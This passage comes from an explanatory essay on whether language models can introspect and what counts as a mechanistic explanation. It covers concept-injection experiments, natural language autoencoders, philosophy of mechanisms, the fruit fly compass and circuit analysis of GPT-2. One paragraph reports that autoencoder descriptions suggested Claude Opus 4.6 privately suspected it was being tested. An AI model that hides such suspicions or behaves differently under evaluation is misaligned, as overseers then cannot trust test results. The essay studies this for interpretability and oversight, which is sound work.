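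Other researchers have reproduced the detection result, but the models they tested were less successful at naming the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald tried 821 concepts on two large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 54 per cent of coherent answers and Llama in 32 per cent, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 trials without an injection, respectively. Neither named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 per cent were "apple". If the models could identify the injected concept even vaguely, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald think the models detect that something is odd and then make up what it was, which is close to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people.

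Some of the detection may not be real either. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection. Even at a layer where it distinguished the two, a strong injection led it to say 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. In smaller models the bias towards "yes" may account for everything. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that injections made a model likelier to say yes to any question, including questions about factual impossibilities. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) measures this bias with

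$$\Delta = \left[s(\text{Yes}) - s(\text{No})\right]_{\text{injected}} - \left[s(\text{Yes}) - s(\text{No})\right]_{\text{baseline}}$$

where $s$ is the score the model gives a word before choosing one. Real detection would make $\Delta$ large for the question about injected thoughts and near zero for an unrelated question. A general bias makes both equally large. In small models, stronger injections increased the bias but not the sensitivity to the question about thoughts.

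A better test is one that a model can't pass through bias alone. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, researchers injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. The model did better when the difference in strength was larger, but only for injections in early layers.

Models may also detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion weights almost always denied that a concept had been injected, but its middle layers contained a clear signal of the injection, which the last layers suppressed. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent and its false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points. The model could also partly tell nine concepts apart, which it couldn't have done by detecting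 only generic noise. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection may have made the right word more likely without the model recognising anything.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a more basic objection. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so success can't show which one the model detects. They added a third kind of trial, in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these prompts as injections. They still failed to distinguish the two when "manipulation of the text" was one of the possible answers.

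This undermines the claim that the models detect interference with their activations in particular. They may still have some access to their own states, because a strange prompt also changes a model's activations, and "something is unusual" is then a correct report. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from, but they argue that a simple rule could produce the same reports, such as one that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. Distinguishing such a rule from real self-monitoring requires evidence about the mechanism. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) begins to look for this evidence in Google's Gemma 3 27B by studying what makes the model report an injection and, separately, what makes it name the injected concept.

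Singh and colleagues also applied a test like Morris and colleagues' onlooker test to models. In an earlier experiment, Llama had learned from examples to predict labels that the experimenters computed from its own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers that saw only the input predicted the labels just as well, so Llama could have succeeded without any inside information about its activations.

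### Translating activations into text

If a model's own reports are unreliable, researchers could train a second model to describe its activations for it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this at Anthropic. They made two copies of the model they wanted to study. The verbaliser $V$ receives an activation $h$ and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor $R$ sees only those paragraphs and has to produce the original activation. The team trained both to minimise the average error

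$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert^2\right]$$

A verbaliser that has never had an activation in its input writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries, written by another Claude model, of the text that had produced each activation. In the main stage, the verbaliser wrote descriptions and received a higher reward the closer the reconstruction came to the original activation. A penalty helped keep its writing readable. By the end, the descriptions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations, up from 30 to 40 per cent after the first stage.

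The training guarantees less than turning Claude's thoughts into text, which is how Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers, describes the method. $\mathcal{L}$ rewards a description only for leading the reconstructor to roughly the right list of numbers, not for being true. For example, when a passage mentioned a historical dynasty, a description might include the false detail that the passage named a particular king. This may not make the reconstruction worse, and may even improve it, if it points the reconstructor towards the right dynasty. The summaries and the penalty make the text readable, so its fluency is no more a sign of accuracy than confidence was in the face experiment. Between 20 and 40 per cent of the variation is also missing, which could include whatever matters for a particular question.

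Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions were usually right about the general theme, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They treat the descriptions as sources of hypotheses to check by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data in which only the prompts, not the replies, had been translated into English.

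The team could also test a description by changing the model's activations. Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the second line then ended with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". This showed that the description had identified something the model used in this case, which reconstruction alone could not show.

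Descriptions of a model's beliefs are harder to check. Some descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, although it hadn't said so. Nobody has an independent record of what it suspected, so the team compared groups of transcripts. Such descriptions were more common on tests than on real conversations, and became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. That is a reason to trust changes in how often they appear across many transcripts, but a much weaker reason to trust any single description.

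## What makes an explanation mechanistic, and how exact must it be?

Even an accurate report of what influenced a choice doesn't explain how the influence worked. Someone who named the detergent Tide might learn that the words "ocean-moon" had prompted her and still not know how her brain got from those words to her answer. A mechanistic explanation is supposed to describe that process. Since the 1990s philosophers have tried to say exactly what such an explanation must contain, mostly by studying successful ones in biology.

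### Parts, activities and organisation

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of its examples is how a nerve cell changes its voltage. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. Its membrane contains sodium channels, proteins that each have a closed pore and a corkscrew-shaped section with positive charges along it. When a voltage change spreads along the membrane, it repels those charges, the corkscrew turns and the pore opens. Other parts of the protein bend into the pore, and their charges make it selective for sodium. Sodium ions are positively charged and more concentrated outside the cell, so they flow in, and the inside may reach about +50 millivolts.

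The entities are the channel and the ions, and the activities are what they do, such as repelling, turning and flowing. The organisation includes where the channel sits, the difference in concentration and the order of the steps. A complete description shows how each stage produces the next. Someone who draws A → B → C but can't say what an arrow stands for has left a gap. Craver warns in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) that words like "encode", "process" and "represent" can hide such gaps.

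Explanations have to stop at some level of detail. Neurobiologists usually stop at molecules and ions, which their field treats as unproblematic, and don't go on to quantum physics. Biologists also leave out details on purpose. Machamer and colleagues call "DNA → RNA → protein" a schema, because biologists can replace each arrow with detailed chemistry when they need to. A sketch, by contrast, has gaps that nobody can fill yet.

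Many philosophers now prefer a looser definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) calls "minimal mechanism". It requires only parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon, so a mechanism may work just once. Organisation remains essential, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates by contrasting a clock with a pile of sand. The grains could all swap places without changing the pile's mass, but a clock with its parts rearranged wouldn't tell the time.

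### Causes and components

A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding the needle still would not prevent it. The philosopher James Woodward based a theory of causation on this difference between predicting an event and changing it. Roughly, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. In his theory, the more questions an explanation answers about what would have happened if things had been different, the deeper it is.

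Craver illustrates the value of such answers with Daniel Povinelli's experiments on chimpanzees. The animals could use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube. When Povinelli added a trap to the bottom of the tube, three of seven learned to insert the stick at the end furthest from the peanut. He then turned the tube over, which made the trap harmless, but they kept inserting the stick at the far end. If Povinelli is right, they had learned a rule without understanding why it worked, so they couldn't tell when the rule was no longer needed.

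Woodward's theory identifies causes, but a mechanistic explanation also has to say which of a system's many parts belong to the mechanism. In 2007 Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism for some behaviour if:

1. the part is inside the system;
2. an intervention on the part's activity would change the behaviour; and
3. an intervention on the behaviour would change the part's activity.

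Craver offers this as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. Removing a real component may change nothing if a backup takes over.

Critics object that a whole and its parts can't cause changes in each other, because they aren't separate things. Making someone remember a word already means changing her neurons. The first condition also has a problem. Stopping a woman's heart ends her mental arithmetic, and hard arithmetic can make her heart beat faster. Her heart is inside her body but not inside her brain, so whether it meets the condition depends on where someone draws the boundary of the system, which the test was supposed to help decide.

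*Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) argues that a component is something that lies causally between a system's input and its output. Two experiments test this, one that changes the input and measures the part, and one that changes the part and measures the output. Both are ordinary tests of cause and effect, and neither requires causation between wholes and parts. The two experiments also have to match, meaning that the change the input causes in the part must be the kind of change that affects the output. This helps rule out the heart as a component of doing arithmetic. Arithmetic makes the heart beat a little faster, but that small change probably doesn't produce the answer, even though stopping the heart would prevent one.

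### The fruit fly's compass

One of the best mechanistic explanations of a cognitive ability concerns the fruit fly's sense of direction. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman held a fly's head still under a microscope while the fly walked on a floating ball, surrounded by a display that moved as it turned. *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* describes how they recorded neurons that connect to the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped region with 16 wedges. A single patch of activity covered five or six wedges, and its position followed the fly's heading. According to *Coupled symmetric and asymmetric circuits underlying spatial orientation in fruit flies*, the patch persists in darkness and moves in the opposite direction to the fly's turns.

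So far this shows that heading is decodable from the ring. Theorists had already proposed a mechanism, called a ring attractor, that would produce such a patch. In a simple version, the activity $r_i$ of wedge $i$ changes according to

$$\tau\frac{dr_i}{dt} = -r_i + \Big[\sum_j w_{ij}\,r_j + b_i\Big]_+$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from wedge $j$, $b_i$ is input from outside the ring, $\tau$ sets the speed of change, and the bracket turns negative totals into zero. Nearby wedges excite each other ($w_{ij}>0$) and distant ones inhibit each other ($w_{ij}<0$). With suitable strengths, one patch keeps itself going and suppresses any rival. It can rest anywhere on the ring, because the connections depend only on the distance between wedges. To move it, something must add more input on one side than on the other.

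The model therefore needs some cells that maintain the patch and others that shift it. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (2017) identifies a second group of neurons that signal how fast the fly is turning. They receive input from the compass neurons and connect back to the ring at a slight offset, some in one direction and some in the other. When the fly turns, the cells offset in one direction become more active and push the patch that way.

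Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested whether the patch sustains itself. They used light to activate compass neurons elsewhere on the ring. The original patch died away and the circuit maintained the artificial one, as the model predicts if the wedges compete. The ring can't represent north and southwest at once, as the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017) puts it. If each neuron had only responded to its own part of the scene, a second patch should have appeared alongside the first.

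The wiring between these cells provides separate evidence. In 2020 Daniel Turner-Evans and colleagues traced it in electron microscope images and found the patterns that theorists had proposed for maintaining the patch, shifting it and tying it to what the fly sees. They also found some connections that the models hadn't predicted.

The evidence that the fly steers by the patch comes from other experiments. In 2019 Jonathan Green, Gaby Maimon and colleagues moved the patch while flies were walking in a straight line, and the flies turned in the direction that would bring it back. The patch therefore affects the fly's turning as well as responding to it. *Coordination through Inhibition* (2021) reports that freely moving flies also have trouble remembering a direction when experimenters disrupt either the stabilising or the updating circuit, and that the two disruptions impair behaviour differently.

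The explanation leaves out most of what happens in these neurons. This is partly justified, because the simulation in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (2017) produced a stable patch under many different settings, and even with much simpler neurons. The pattern of excitation and inhibition seems to matter far more than the fine details of each cell.

### An exact model of unknown parts

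A model can predict a system's behaviour extremely well before anyone knows what its variables stand for. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical impulse in the giant nerve fibre of the squid. The part that describes the potassium current is

$$I_K = \bar g_K\, n^4\,(V - E_K), \qquad \frac{dn}{dt} = \alpha(V)(1-n) - \beta(V)\,n$$

Here $V$ is the voltage across the membrane, $E_K$ is the voltage at which no potassium current flows, and $\bar g_K$ is the membrane's maximum conductance to potassium. The variable $n$ lies between 0 and 1 and changes at rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which Hodgkin and Huxley fitted to their measurements. With similar terms for sodium and a small leak, the equations reproduce the shape and speed of the impulse.

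The fourth power makes the conductance rise slowly and then quickly, as it does in the squid. A natural interpretation is that potassium can pass only when four independent gates, each open with probability $n$, are all open. Hodgkin and Huxley chose four partly for convenience, noting that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better but wasn't worth the extra complication, so the fit couldn't show that there were four gates. Biologists later found that these potassium channels do have four subunits, each with its own voltage sensor, which means the interpretation was roughly right.

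Hodgkin and Huxley said that their model fell short of an explanation. Craver agrees, and compares it to Ptolemy's system for predicting where the planets would appear. *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (Kaplan and Craver, 2011) proposed the model-to-mechanism mapping rule, or 3M, to separate models that explain from models that only predict. Under 3M, a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. The ring equation meets this rule, since $r_i$ is the activity in a wedge and $w_{ij}$ stands for connections that anatomists have found, whereas in 1952 nobody could say what Hodgkin and Huxley's $n$ corresponded to.

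Levy (2014), in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?*, argues against Craver that Hodgkin and Huxley deliberately left molecules out of their model, which explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the combined result of many small events. The two positions are closer than they look, because they concern different questions. The equations explain why the cell fires an impulse of a particular shape, given how the membrane's conductance depends on voltage, but explaining that dependence took knowledge of the channels.

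### Explanations that leave mechanisms out

David Marr held that any information-processing system needs explaining at three levels. The computational level says what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level gives the representations and the steps, and the implementational level gives the physical parts. At the top level, the fly's compass adds up its turns:

$$\theta(t) = \theta(0) + \int_0^t \omega(s)\,ds$$

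where $\theta$ is the heading and $\omega$ is the speed of turning. The algorithm is to shift a patch around a ring, and the implementation is a set of neurons. Marr thought that researchers could study the top level largely independently of the bottom one. Egan, in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and Neural Mechanisms*, goes further and defends explanations that work by identifying the mathematical function a system computes and showing how computing it amounts to exercising the ability in a normal environment.

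*A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (van Bree, 2023) argues that the top level states only what needs explaining, and that a mechanism must supply the other two levels. By that standard, much of neuroscience is "premechanistic". Suppose researchers find four brain regions whose activity correlates with four stages of understanding a sentence. They stimulate each region, find that this disrupts the expected stage, and work out the order in which the regions act. They would have good causal evidence about where and when the processing happens, but they still couldn't say how the neurons in any of these regions carry it out.

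Robert Cummins's functional analysis explains an ability by breaking it down into simpler ones. Column addition, for example, consists of adding two digits, carrying and moving one place to the left. But several analyses may fit the same ability. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, it described a correct way to add, but not the one it had used. Craver makes the same point with a slide rule, which multiplies by adding lengths marked on logarithmic scales. People don't multiply that way in their heads. He calls an account of how a system could work a how-possibly model, and asks for a how-actually model, which describes how the system does work. In 2011 he and Gualtiero Piccinini argued that functional analyses are sketches of mechanisms, which researchers complete by finding the parts.

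Dynamical models describe how a system changes over time, often without mentioning its parts. If people move their two index fingers alternately, one inwards as the other goes outwards, and gradually speed up, they suddenly switch to moving both inwards and outwards together. Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz modelled this in 1985 with

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi$$

where $\phi$ is how far the fingers are out of step. Moving together ($\phi=0$) is always stable. Alternating ($\phi=180°$) is stable only while $4b$ is greater than $a$, and $b/a$ falls as the fingers speed up. The equation predicts that the switch will happen and that it goes in one direction only. Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein count such models as explanations in their own right. By Kaplan and Craver's rule this one only redescribes the movement, because $a$ and $b$ don't correspond to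 anything in the nervous system.

An example from Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, is harder to reconcile with the rule. Neurons with quite different ion channels can start firing in the same characteristic way. Mathematicians have shown that detailed equations for many of these neurons reduce to the same short equation near the point where firing begins. This explains why the neurons behave alike. A description of any one neuron's channels wouldn't explain it, because the channels differ from neuron to neuron.

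Mazviita Chirimuuta makes a different case in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014). Many brain circuits divide each neuron's response by the total activity around it, which in a simple form is

$$R_i = \frac{D_i}{\sigma + \sum_k D_k}$$

Here $D_i$ is the neuron's input and $\sigma$ is a constant. With $\sigma = 10$, inputs of 10 and 30 give responses of 0.2 and 0.6. If the inputs become ten times stronger, as they might in brighter light, the responses rise only to 0.24 and 0.73 and keep the same ratio. Neurons have a maximum firing rate, so this is an efficient way to preserve contrast in both dim and bright light. Chirimuuta argues that we can explain why circuits with different parts carry out the same computation by citing this efficiency, without describing the mechanism in any of them.

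Some mechanists reply that all these models still describe mechanisms, only abstractly. That may be true of Ross's neurons, since the equation they share describes what their mechanisms have in common. The reply is less convincing for explanations that appeal to efficiency. They explain why a circuit computes one thing and not another, and an engineer could know every part of the circuit without knowing that.

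### Is more detail better?

Kaplan and Craver claimed, according to Ross, that a model explains more as it includes more relevant detail. Chirimuuta took them to mean that more detail is always better. That would be an odd rule, since too much detail can make a map useless for finding a road. Craver and Kaplan replied in 2020 that they had meant only that some details of the mechanism are necessary, and that irrelevant ones add nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry, which Craver co-wrote, says the same and adds that an explanation need only be as exact as its purpose requires.

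Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, thinks even the modest version is mistaken. He thinks much of the dispute comes from confusing mechanisms in the world, models of them, and the explanations people give using those models. The more scientists know about a mechanism, the better they can explain what it does, but that doesn't mean they should put everything they know into one model. They may need several models that simplify in incompatible ways, none of which would improve by incorporating the others.

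Hochstein applies this to Chirimuuta's example. A computation that is efficient in one kind of circuit may be wasteful in another, so researchers need to know about the circuit to tell whether efficiency explains its behaviour. The model itself doesn't have to include the circuit. In practice, researchers would need this knowledge even if, as one could object, it gives them a reason to trust the explanation but doesn't make the explanation better.

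Hochstein finds the same confusion in two other disputes. Craver sometimes says that mechanisms are themselves explanations, while William Bechtel objects that explaining is something people do. Hochstein considers this mostly a disagreement about words, since Craver also distinguishes mechanisms from descriptions of them. In the other dispute, Silberstein has argued that brains aren't mechanisms, because their networks don't divide into separate, localised parts. Hochstein replies that researchers are the ones who divide a system and locate its functions. A mechanism's parts can be spread out, or change with circumstances, and still produce its behaviour.

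Hochstein's distinctions don't determine which details matter in a given case. Woodward's account suggests that a detail is relevant if changing it would change the behaviour being explained. The fly simulations apply this test by varying properties of the neurons to see whether the patch persists.

### Applying the standard to neural networks

Anyone with an artificial network's weights can meet Kaplan and Craver's rule perfectly by writing out the network's equations, because every variable corresponds to a part and every dependency to an operation, with no gaps. Yet a printout of 70 billion weights wouldn't help anybody understand why Llama produced a particular word. The Stanford Encyclopedia also requires explanations to pick out what is relevant and to be intelligible to people with the right background. The main difficulty with networks is finding parts worth describing, whereas with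 brains it is often discovering what the parts do.

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) recommends the strategies that biologists use. Researchers break an ability into simpler functions, locate each function in the network, and put the pieces back together to see whether they work. The pieces may be groups of neurons or patterns of activation that no programmer specified. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) sets out much the same approach, with examples from image recognition and language models.

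Kästner and Crook's main example comes from Olah and colleagues' work on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Some of its neurons respond to curves. The researchers followed the connections back from these neurons through five layers and found that early neurons detect simple edges, which later neurons combine into lines and then into curves. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but a few sentences can describe its algorithm. The curve neurons also responded to artificial curves with different colours and fillings, which suggests that they weren't just detecting particular curved objects. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same algorithm, and the new network responded to images much as the original did.

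Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test of the explanation. It shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect curves in roughly the way InceptionV1 does. Similar responses alone wouldn't show that InceptionV1 uses that algorithm, just as a slide rule's correct answers don't show how people multiply. The connections the team had already traced make this a how-actually explanation.

Such explanations should also help predict behaviour in new situations. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if it had a label saying "phone" on it. Ordinary testing hadn't revealed this. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both a thing and its written name, which explains the mistake and suggests that other labels would cause similar ones.

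Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, formally define the field's explanations as ones that are about the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, give causal mechanisms, and can be refuted. A probe's accuracy doesn't meet this definition because it gives no causal mechanism. Neither does an attribution of belief that allows a new exception for every failure, because it can't be refuted. They also argue that the field makes sense because networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. This may hold for curve detectors but fail elsewhere, since some behaviour could depend on so many small effects that no short description would capture it.

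The revised version of Craver's test is demanding even for familiar results. Harmful prompts produce more activation along a model's refusal direction than harmless ones do, because of how researchers compute the direction, and adding activation along it makes the model refuse. The direction therefore seems to be an intermediate step between the prompt and the refusal. But if an experimenter adds more activation than any ordinary prompt would produce, the two experiments don't match, and the added activation might cause refusal by a different route. Even if the amounts match, a complete explanation in Machamer and colleagues' sense would also have to include how earlier layers produce the direction and how later layers use it.

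## How are mechanisms found inside a neural network?

Researchers usually look for the components that produce a behaviour by changing activations and measuring the effect on the output. In an ablation, the experimenter runs the network on a prompt and removes one component's contribution by replacing its output with something uninformative. The later layers run as normal, and the experimenter measures how much worse the answer becomes. The simplest replacement is zero, but the later layers may never normally receive a zero there. Mean ablation therefore uses the component's average output over many prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on an unrelated prompt.

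Steering pushes an activation in a chosen direction, such as a refusal direction. It usually replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ the strength. Steering can show that a direction is able to change behaviour, but a large $\alpha$ may put the network in a state that no prompt would produce.

Activation patching compares two prompts. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer is "John". The experimenter then:

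1. runs the original (clean) prompt and saves the activations;
2. runs the altered (corrupted) prompt and records the answer;
3. runs the corrupted prompt again, overwriting one component's activation with the saved clean one, and lets the later layers recompute.

The answer is usually measured in logits, the scores a network gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. Suppose that the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one and 1 after the patch. The patch has restored half of the effect:

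$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{1-(-2)}{4-(-2)} = 0.5$$

These shares needn't add up to 1. If one head passes the crucial information to another, patching either one may restore everything. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result can also change with the choice of corrupted prompt and measure.

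### Who got the drink?

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used such methods in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads, completes the sentence about Mary and John. The model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of such sentences. The average logit difference between the two names is 3.56, which makes the right one about 35 times as likely.

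A simple algorithm would give the right answer by finding all the names, crossing out any that appear twice and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that a circuit of 26 attention heads does roughly this. They traced the circuit backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes through the network. This separates a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other heads. They took the replacement activations from the same sentence with three unrelated names.

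The team patched the direct route to the output and found three heads that pushed it strongly towards the right name and two that pushed it away. They then looked for earlier heads that affected where those three attend, and for still earlier heads that affected those heads in turn. They found seven kinds of head in all.

| Kind of head | Where it works | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | The word after the first "John" | Records that the word before was "John" |
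| Duplicate token | The second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and passes on its position |
| Induction | The second "John" | Uses the previous-token record to find the word after the first "John", which also shows that the name is a repeat |
| S-inhibition | The final "to" | Attends to the second "John" and makes the name movers attend less to the first |
| Name mover | The final "to" | Attends mostly to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
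| Negative name mover | The final "to" | Attends to names and lowers their scores |
| Backup name mover | The final "to" | Copies the name if the name movers are missing |

The team also tested whether name movers copy names by calculating what each head would output if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

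Another experiment tested what information the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on. Patching in their outputs from sentences that implied a different position for the first "John" did at least 88 per cent as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position did less than 8 per cent as much. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore seem to pass on where the repeated name is, not which name it is.

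The account covers only attention heads, but GPT-2 can't do the task if every MLP after the first layer is removed. Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLPs to later work.

### Three tests of a circuit

The team scored the circuit $C$ by mean-ablating everything outside it and measuring the average logit difference, $F(C)$. The whole model $M$ scores $F(M) = 3.56$.

A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the model. This circuit scored 0.46 lower than the model, keeping 87 per cent of the model's performance.

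Completeness requires the circuit to include everything the model uses. Imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task. A description of one would be perfectly faithful but would miss half of the mechanism. To detect this, the experimenter removes the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and the model, and checks that

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

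stays small. It did when the team chose $K$ at random or removed all the heads of one kind. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole score. The circuit therefore fails this test, and the sets that exposed the failure mostly had no obvious interpretation.

Minimality requires that removing any head in the circuit affects the score, at least when some of the other heads have already been removed. Every head met this requirement, but removing some of them changed the score by only about 1 per cent of its original value.

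Choosing a circuit by faithfulness alone can select the worse explanation. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the full circuit, but it was much easier to show that it was incomplete.

The explanation also predicts errors on new sentences. If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something to Mary. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the added sentence mentioned John instead. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

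### When other parts compensate

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, where the difference fell by 0.28 from 2.57. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Judging the name movers by ablation alone would therefore make them seem unimportant.

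When an attention head is removed, the rest of the network can compensate, which researchers call self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measure it by comparing how much a head directly adds to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text. It was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

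Perhaps 30 per cent of the compensation for a removed head happens without any other part taking over. Before producing its logits, a network divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number, and everything left in the stream ends up larger than it would have been.

Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that the rest learn to work without them. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found compensation in models trained without it.

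Some apparent backups may just be components that suppress the answer less than before. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair in the GPT-2 circuit to the two negative name movers. They normally lower the score of the name that the name movers promote, and they lower it less once the name movers are removed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They studied four models judging whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. The team varied the signal in these neurons gradually instead of deleting it, on a scale where $\lambda = 1$ is normal, 0 is neutral and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They found that another part's contribution to the right answer follows

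$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where "own" is what the part contributes when the signal is neutral. If $\gamma$ is negative, the part works against the signal, and its contribution rises as the signal weakens. With own = 1 and $\gamma = -3$, for example, it lowers the right answer's score by 2 in the normal network and raises it by 1 when the signal is neutral. An experimenter who saw only the ablation might think that a backup had switched on.

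Of the 81 parts tested, 68 fitted the straight line, which also predicted their contributions at intermediate signal strengths fairly well. A real emergency backup would do little until the signal had fallen far enough, then respond sharply. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads the team could test fitted the line, and all seven worked against the signal.

This explains the heads better than the idea that they are unused spares, but it may not cover every case, since three of the GPT-2 heads didn't fit. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also reports that backup heads and suppressing heads respond separately when researchers remove heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. The backup heads became more active when the researchers removed the retrieval heads entirely, but not when they cut only the direct connections from those heads to the backups. At least some of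 the compensation must therefore happen indirectly.

A backup head that does nothing in the intact network can look like an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating each head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them. They then rank the heads by how much their effect grows when the name movers are removed. Their method ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that examined only the intact network. Adding the heads it found to an incomplete circuit reduced the circuit's incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24.

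### Birdsong after a lesion

In brains, switching off a part can have the opposite effect, making the part look more important than it is. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) injected a drug into the brains of zebra finches to silence an area called Nif. The birds' songs degraded and came to resemble the babbling of young birds that are still learning. This result alone would suggest that Nif helps to produce the song, but other birds whose Nif was permanently destroyed sang almost normally as soon as they resumed singing two days later, with no chance to practise in between.

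Nif sends signals to a second area, HVC, which generates the song's timing. In another experiment, the team recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain. HVC's resting activity dropped at once, then recovered over several hours, and by the second day the song had reliably returned to its original form. The more of Nif they had destroyed, the more HVC's activity during song changed at first. In a simulation, neurons that adjusted their own excitability were enough to restore the pattern. Silencing Nif had evidently disrupted the song by disturbing HVC, which could generate the timing without Nif once it had adjusted.

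An ablation measures both what a part contributes and how the rest of the system responds to its loss. GPT-2's weights stay fixed, so its other parts compensate within a single run, which hides the damage. The finch's brain needed hours or days to adjust, so testing it too early would have made a temporary disturbance look like a lost function.

### Tracing the capital of Texas

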